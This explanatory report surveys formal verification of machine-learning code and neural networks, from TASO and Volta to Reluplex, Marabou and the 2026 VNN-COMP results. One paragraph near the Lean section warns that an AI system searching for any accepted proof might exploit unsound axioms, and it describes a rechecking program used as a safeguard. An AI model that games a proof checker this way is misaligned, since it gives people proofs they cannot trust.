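*TASO* (Jia, Padon and colleagues, 2019), with Aiken as last author, applied this idea to neural networks. Machine learning software represents a network as a graph of operations and speeds it up by replacing parts of the graph with equivalent ones. For example, (A × B) × C equals A × (B × C) for matrices. If A and B are 1,000 by 1,000 and C is a single column, the first order takes about a billion multiplications and the second takes two million. Engineers usually write these replacement rules by hand. TensorFlow had 155 of them, in about 53,000 lines of code, and a mistake in any one could corrupt the networks it rewrote.

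TASO finds the rules itself by generating every graph with up to four operations, running them all on the same random inputs and pairing those with identical outputs. Removing redundant pairs left 743 candidate rules. The Z3 solver proved all of them from 43 basic properties of the operations, such as the associativity of matrix multiplication. The researchers wrote these properties by hand and used Z3 to check them for arrays of up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4. With TASO's optimisations, four newer network designs ran between 1.3 and 2.8 times as fast as in existing software.

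During development, the researchers found bugs in the generator through candidates that Z3 could not prove. In the final experiments, though, every candidate that passed the random tests was correct. Jia and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of branches in these graphs. They also cite a result that two different programs made only of linear operations agree on a random input with probability at most 1 in 2³², given the range of numbers TASO uses. So Aiken's earlier claim that empirical verification is all but impossible is wrong for code of this kind, where random tests already work very well and proofs add certainty.

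### Checking GPU code

TASO's proofs assume that the code for each operation is correct, much as Certigrad's assume that Eigen is. On a GPU, that code consists of kernels, small programs that run on thousands of parallel threads. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a tool that proves that an optimised kernel computes the same thing as a simple reference version. Aiken is again the last author, and his co-authors include Rahul Sharma, his former student and collaborator on loop invariants.

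Kernels are hard to test for two reasons. First, optimisation changes the order of additions, which slightly changes the rounded result. Testers therefore have to tolerate small differences, so they may miss a real bug that causes only a small difference. Second, kernels can contain data races, in which one thread writes to a memory location while another is using it and the result depends on which gets there first. A race may show up only in very rare runs.

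Volta runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula in the inputs. It runs the threads in one fixed order and checks for races and deadlocks. The researchers proved that if it finds neither in this run, every other order gives the same formulas. They checked the central step of the proof in the proof assistant Agda. Volta then uses algebra to decide whether the two kernels' formulas are equal.

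Softmax, a step in every large language model, shows how this works. It turns scores x₁, x₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1 by dividing each e^xᵢ by the sum of all of them. Fast kernels first subtract the largest score, M, from every score. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, e^−M, so the answer doesn't change. Z3 could not prove this equality for the fast attention kernels the researchers tested, even with a rule for multiplying exponentials, so they wrote their own procedure and proved that it always gives the right answer for a large class of such formulas.

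| Kernels | Source | Result | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up a list, versions 2–4 | NVIDIA tutorial | Equivalent to version 1 | Under 0.01 s |
| Adding up a list, versions 5–7 | NVIDIA tutorial | Data races | About 0.001 s |
| Matrix multiplication, versions 2–7 | Online tutorial | Equivalent to version 1 | 121–129 s |
| FlashAttention, three versions | Written by people | Equivalent to simple attention | 158–163 s |
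| Image convolution | Language model | Equivalent to a simple version | 46 s |
| Matrix multiplication, three versions | Claude Code | Equivalent to a simple version | 42–53 s |

The races in the NVIDIA tutorial arise because the code relies on threads staying in step without explicit synchronization, a practice that NVIDIA later deprecated. Volta also found known races in five kernels from two widely used open-source projects, and found none in the fixed versions. While checking the convolution kernel, which ran almost 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's, the researchers noticed that current NVIDIA GPUs let a program read past the end of a shared array without an error. NVIDIA's own checking tool can also miss these reads, and future hardware may not allow them.

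Volta, like Certigrad, treats numbers as exact, so it can miss errors that arise in floating-point arithmetic. In softmax, for example, e¹⁰⁰ is too large to represent in 32-bit arithmetic, so the simple version fails on a score of 100 while the version that subtracts M works. Volta finds the two equivalent. Here the optimised kernel is the better one, but Volta would also accept a change that replaced the working version with the failing one. It also ignores conversions between number formats, so it would not flag a kernel that switched to lower precision.

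Each proof also holds only for fixed array sizes and a fixed number of threads. Volta compares one block of threads from each kernel and assumes the other blocks behave the same way. It does not yet support square roots or the newer asynchronous GPU instructions.

### Proofs about rounding

*Automatic Verification of Floating-Point Accumulation Networks* (Zhang and Aiken, 2025) studied short sequences of additions that keep track of their own rounding errors. With three-digit decimal numbers, for instance, 123 + 0.456 rounds to 123, and an operation called TwoSum returns both 123 and the lost 0.456. Programmers combine such steps to calculate with more digits than the hardware supports, and they have to decide which errors are small enough to discard.

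The designers of one widely used algorithm got this wrong when they published a bound of 2 × 2⁻¹⁰⁶ on its relative error. In 2017 other researchers found inputs on which two discarded errors reinforced each other, giving an error of 2.25 × 2⁻¹⁰⁶. The difference is tiny, and the algorithm remains useful.

Asking a solver to check such a bound directly, bit by bit, is impractical, and attempts had not finished after several days. Zhang and Aiken instead summarize each number by its sign, its exponent, and how many zeros or ones stand at each end of its digits. The rules of addition then become simple inequalities between whole numbers. If the solver finds that no values can satisfy these inequalities and break the bound, the bound is proved. If it finds such values, the answer is unknown, because the summary may allow combinations that actual numbers never produce. In the cases they tried,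 the solver finished in under a second and the proved bounds were the best possible. They also used the method to prove the correctness of a new addition algorithm that is faster and more accurate than the previous best.

Certigrad and Volta lack proofs like these, which are about the arithmetic that computers actually perform. But these proofs cover short sequences of operations designed for very high precision, while machine learning mostly uses low precision and adds up thousands of terms, so they don't fill the gap in Certigrad's theorem. A 2023 paper that Aiken co-wrote is closer to that gap, at least in subject. The paper is about the correctness of automatic differentiation when a network's parameters are numbers a machine can represent.

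### Neural networks in Lean today

Other researchers have continued the work in Lean. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020) proves a "probably approximately correct" guarantee for learning decision stumps, classifiers that compare one quantity with a threshold. Unlike Certigrad's proof, this guarantee covers the outcome of training, though only for about the simplest classifier possible. Writing the proof also revealed errors in several textbook-style accounts of this classic result.

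*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, an online book, comes closest to a modern Certigrad. It has machine-checked proofs of the gradients of most common network layers, including convolution and the self-attention used in language models, and of several whole networks. Selsam and colleagues had expected that developers would one day be able to use standard libraries instead of writing the mathematics themselves, and now they can. The book's proofs take their definition of a derivative from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and add no axioms to Lean's own three.

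The book also narrows the gap between the proof and the program. A short program prints the GPU code from the same data structure that the theorems describe, so nobody has to copy a formula by hand. Users still have to trust that the printed code has the meaning assumed in the proofs, and that the compiler translates it correctly. For some layers the theorems exclude isolated points. For example, ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, has no derivative at zero.

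Theorems also bound rounding error, but the bounds are very loose. For a small digit classifier, the proved limit on how far rounding can move the output scores is 5,100, while the measured shift was 0.000016. A limit that large gives no practical assurance about the classifier's answers. According to the book, larger networks will need checks on particular runs instead of worst-case bounds.

The labor required was a serious obstacle to this kind of work in 2017. Selsam and colleagues found that their method substantially increased the total workload, although it made the work less mentally demanding. AI systems can now do much of the proving, as Claude did for 123 open-source libraries in 2026. Those libraries were ordinary software, but Lean checks a proof about gradients the same way whoever wrote it, so AI should also reduce the labor of verifying machine learning code wherever the mathematics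 is already in a library.

Unsound axioms also become more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce. Selsam and colleagues were relaxed about their early, unsound axioms because a developer acting in good faith was very unlikely to exploit them by accident. An AI system that searches for any proof Lean will accept might well exploit them. As a safeguard, the Lean 4 book uses a separate program that rechecks 49 of its main theorems and rejects any that depend on an axiom outside the permitted three, but the program cannot detect a theorem that states the wrong thing.

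## How far did Aiken's students and Stanford colleagues take verification into neural networks?

Aiken's own papers concern code, including the code that trains and runs neural networks, but some people close to him worked on verifying the networks themselves. One was Osbert Bastani, his doctoral student from 2012 to 2018. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) studied adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Aiken was not a co-author. Bastani's co-authors worked at Microsoft Research and the universities of Cambridge and Pennsylvania, and included Aditya Nori, who had worked with Aiken on loop invariants.

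At the time, researchers usually judged a network's robustness by running an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. To improve the network, they added those examples to its training data, retrained it and ran the same algorithm again. If the algorithm found fewer examples, they concluded that the network had become more robust. Bastani and colleagues suspected that such a network might have learned to resist only that algorithm, a form of overfitting.

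They wanted a measure that did not depend on the choice of algorithm, so they used pointwise robustness, the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. For an image, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

### Turning a network into constraints

Most of the networks they studied consist of linear steps, which are easy to write as equations. The exceptions are mainly ReLU units, which output max(x, 0). Bastani and colleagues wrote a ReLU with input x and output y as

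(x < 0 and y = 0) or (x ≥ 0 and y = x).

They added the condition that one label's score is at least as high as every other label's. An input satisfies all these constraints exactly when the network gives it that label. Pointwise robustness is then the distance from a given input to the nearest one that satisfies the constraints for a wrong label.

Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, which is too many to search one by one. Bastani and colleagues avoided this by running the network on the original image, noting which ReLUs were on, and searching only among images that leave every ReLU in the same state. The network is linear within that region, so finding the nearest adversarial example there is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Their method took about 1.5 seconds per image.

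They tested the method on LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and counted the images with an adversarial example within a distance of 20. They compared the method with the search algorithm from the paper that first reported adversarial examples.

| Version of LeNet | Found by the older method | Found by the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained twice against the older method | 0.99% | 6.97% |
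| Retrained twice against the new method | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Retraining against the older method cut the figure measured by that method by a quarter but hardly changed the figure measured by the new one, which is consistent with the suspected overfitting. A third, very fast search algorithm found just one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images, so anyone relying on it would have thought LeNet almost perfectly robust.

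The results were worse on a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The new method found adversarial examples for 61.5% of images, and retraining reduced this only to 59.6%.

These figures measure robustness without proving it, as a toy network shows. Suppose it has one input x and one ReLU, and the right label's score exceeds the wrong label's by

3 + x − 5 × max(x − 1, 0).

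At x = 0 the ReLU is off and this margin is 3. While the ReLU stays off, the margin is 3 + x, which falls to zero at x = −3, so the method gives a distance of 3. Above x = 1 the ReLU is on and the margin is 8 − 4x, which falls to zero at x = 2. The true distance is therefore 2, but the method misses it because it searches only where the ReLU is off. Every adversarial example the method finds is real, so 7.15% is a minimum, and a network for which it found none could still have many.

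Bastani is now an associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania. His group, trustML@Penn, works on probabilistic guarantees for software with machine learning components.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, all at Stanford, published *Reluplex* in 2017. It cited Bastani's paper as an example of work that fixes the state of every ReLU and so verifies only an approximation. The Reluplex method considers both states of a ReLU, but only when necessary.

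Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex starts with values that may break some constraints and repairs them step by step. Reluplex treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables that can be temporarily inconsistent. When they are, it adjusts one to fit the other, then repairs any other constraint this breaks. It splits the problem into one case with the ReLU on and one with it off only after it has repaired the same ReLU five times.

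To prove that the toy network is robust at x = 0 up to a distance of 1.5, a verifier looks for an x between −1.5 and 1.5 where the margin is zero or less. With the ReLU off, the margin is 3 + x, which is at least 1.5. With it on, the margin is 8 − 4x, which is at least 2. Neither case contains such an x, so the network is robust up to that distance.

A verifier can often rule out one case without splitting. For example, if x is at most 0, the ReLU's input x − 1 is always negative, so the ReLU must be off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for bounds of this kind to settle all the others.

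They tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes the distance between two aircraft and their directions and speeds, and scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

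General-purpose solvers could not handle these networks. On eight simple test problems, with four hours for each, Z3, the solver that Sharma and Aiken had used for loop invariants, solved none. The best of the other existing solvers managed three, and Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that matter for the aircraft:

| Property | Networks where proved | Where violated | Unfinished |
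|---|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring instruction in similar conditions | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead (two properties, 42 networks each) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Six properties, each for one network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

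One of the single-network proofs shows that the network will always advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous instruction even when the other aircraft is far away, so the error was in the specification.

The proofs were slow, with the 41 for the top row taking 110 hours in total. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It regularly measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected its equations if the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

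### Combining attacks with proofs

Isil Dillig of the University of Texas at Austin also wrote her doctorate under Aiken, according to her biography in the *Announcement of winners for the Student Research Competition* from PLDI, a programming languages conference. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019), which Dillig and three co-authors published at PLDI, presented a faster approach to network verification. Its tool, Charon, alternates between looking for an adversarial example and looking for a proof.

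Charon's proofs use abstraction: they calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output, though it may be wider than necessary. In the toy network, when x is between −1.5 and 1.5, the ReLU's output is between 0 and 0.5. Taking the worst value of each term gives a margin of at least 3 − 1.5 − 5 × 0.5 = −1. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the margin is always positive. The bound is too low because it combines x = −1.5 with a ReLU output that occurs only at x = 1.5.

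Splitting the input range at 0 solves this. For x between −1.5 and 0, the ReLU outputs 0, so the margin is at least 1.5. For x between 0 and 1.5, the margin is at least 3 + 0 − 2.5 = 0.5. The margin is positive on both halves, which completes the proof.

Charon first uses gradients to search for an adversarial example. If it finds none, it chooses a type of abstraction and attempts a proof. If the proof fails, it splits the inputs into two regions and repeats these steps on each. Anderson and colleagues used machine learning to choose the abstraction and where to split. As with Sharma and Aiken's invariants, a bad choice wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

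On hundreds of robustness problems for image classifiers, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, another verifier, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. The comparison puts Reluplex at a disadvantage, because its main test had been on networks with five inputs, while an image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values.

### From Reluplex to Marabou

Reluplex's successor, Marabou, began as a new implementation of the same procedure and later adopted abstraction. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that calculates bounds through the whole network every time it splits a case. This version also replaces the Reluplex procedure with one that adds up how badly the current values violate the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero. Katz, Barrett and Julian co-wrote the paper.

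Researchers have used Marabou beyond image classifiers and aircraft, including on Decima, a neural network that schedules computing jobs. They checked whether users could get a job run earlier by misstating the resources it needed. This was impossible for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined, but Marabou found some exceptions.

Marabou can also produce a certificate for a separate program to check. When a case has no solution, the certificate gives multipliers that combine the constraints into an obvious contradiction. In the toy network with the ReLU on, an adversarial example would need x ≤ 1.5 and 8 − 4x ≤ 0. Multiplying the first inequality by four and adding the second gives 8 ≤ 6. The checker only has to do this arithmetic, so it can catch a false proof caused by a bug in Marabou's much more complicated search. In 2024 the certificates worked with only some of Marabou's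 features.

### What verifiers could do by 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, has grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. Marabou came second in 2023 but did not enter in 2026.

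The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It uses a graphics processor to calculate bounds and splits a problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

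The aircraft networks are now easy. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the five that Reluplex had left unfinished. Other sets were much harder:

| Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
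| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformer problem set uses unusually small networks and leaves out images that a simple verifier could handle.

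The transformer results also show why certificates matter. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than the winner. No other tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the designers had removed most images with adversarial examples, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the main track, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it proved all 200. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

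Networks that a verifier can prove robust are also still much less accurate. One 2026 set used CIFAR-10 networks trained specifically to be provably robust. When each pixel could change by up to 8 on the 255-point scale, the standard-width network classified 57.19% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 35.49%. Bastani's CIFAR-10 network was 91.31% accurate before retraining, but had no such proofs.

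The sentence classifiers come closest to a safety check on a chatbot. Some of them recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is a robot. A language model turns each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of numbers, and the verifier checks that a small classifier gives the same answer throughout a box containing those lists. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and the proofs do not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

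Verification work on language models is still small in scale. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies guaranteed bounds to models up to GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The bounds cover small changes to the numbers that represent the words, rather than changes to the words themselves. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove a property that is true. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

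### Aiken's place at Stanford

Aiken did not co-write the papers on robustness, Charon, Reluplex or Marabou. He supervised Bastani while Bastani was working on robustness, and he had supervised Dillig years before Charon. His connection with Reluplex is more distant, through Barrett and Dill, fellow computer scientists at Stanford.

Barrett, Dill and Kochenderfer, who co-wrote Reluplex, helped to build Stanford's main centre for this research, the Stanford Center for AI Safety, but Aiken did not. An early description of the centre names the three in a team of four professors, with a mission to develop "rigorous techniques for building safe and trustworthy AI systems". Barrett and Kochenderfer now direct it with Grace Gao, who works on navigation and autonomous systems. The centre's *Our People* page lists Dill among the affiliated faculty but does not list Aiken. Aiken's faculty page at Stanford's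 Institute for Human-Centered AI gives his professorship in computer science and no role in AI safety.
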